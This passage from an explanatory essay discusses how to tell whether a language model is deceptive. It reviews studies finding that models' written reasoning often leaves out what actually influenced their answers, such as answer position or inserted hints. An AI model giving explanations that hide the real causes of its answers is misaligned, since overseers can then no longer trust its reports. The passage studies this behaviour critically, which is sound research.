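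Separating beliefs from desires is harder with a language model than it was with the students Davidson tested in 1954. He could find out what a student thought about the die and assume that this would stay the same while he varied the money. Someone offering a language model the same bets would first have to show that changing the prizes did not change its beliefs about the die.

### Asking a model why

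It may seem easier to read the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. If this reasoning is sincere, it should mention both the pro attitude and the belief. Smith and colleagues think it is a sound way to label examples of deception in current models, though it may not be enough in the future.

Miles Turpin and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions too, and wrote explanations that didn't mention its position. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar test on newer models that write out longer reasoning, adding hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7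 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

As with the shoppers and their stockings, the position of an answer may have caused a model to treat it as correct without being the model's *reason* for giving it. But the results show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence for C2. It helps us identify the pro attitude and belief to look for, and so bears on C1, but we still have to find out whether they made any difference. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) suggested a way to do this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a model's written reasoning short, or inserted a mistake, and checked whether its final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others.
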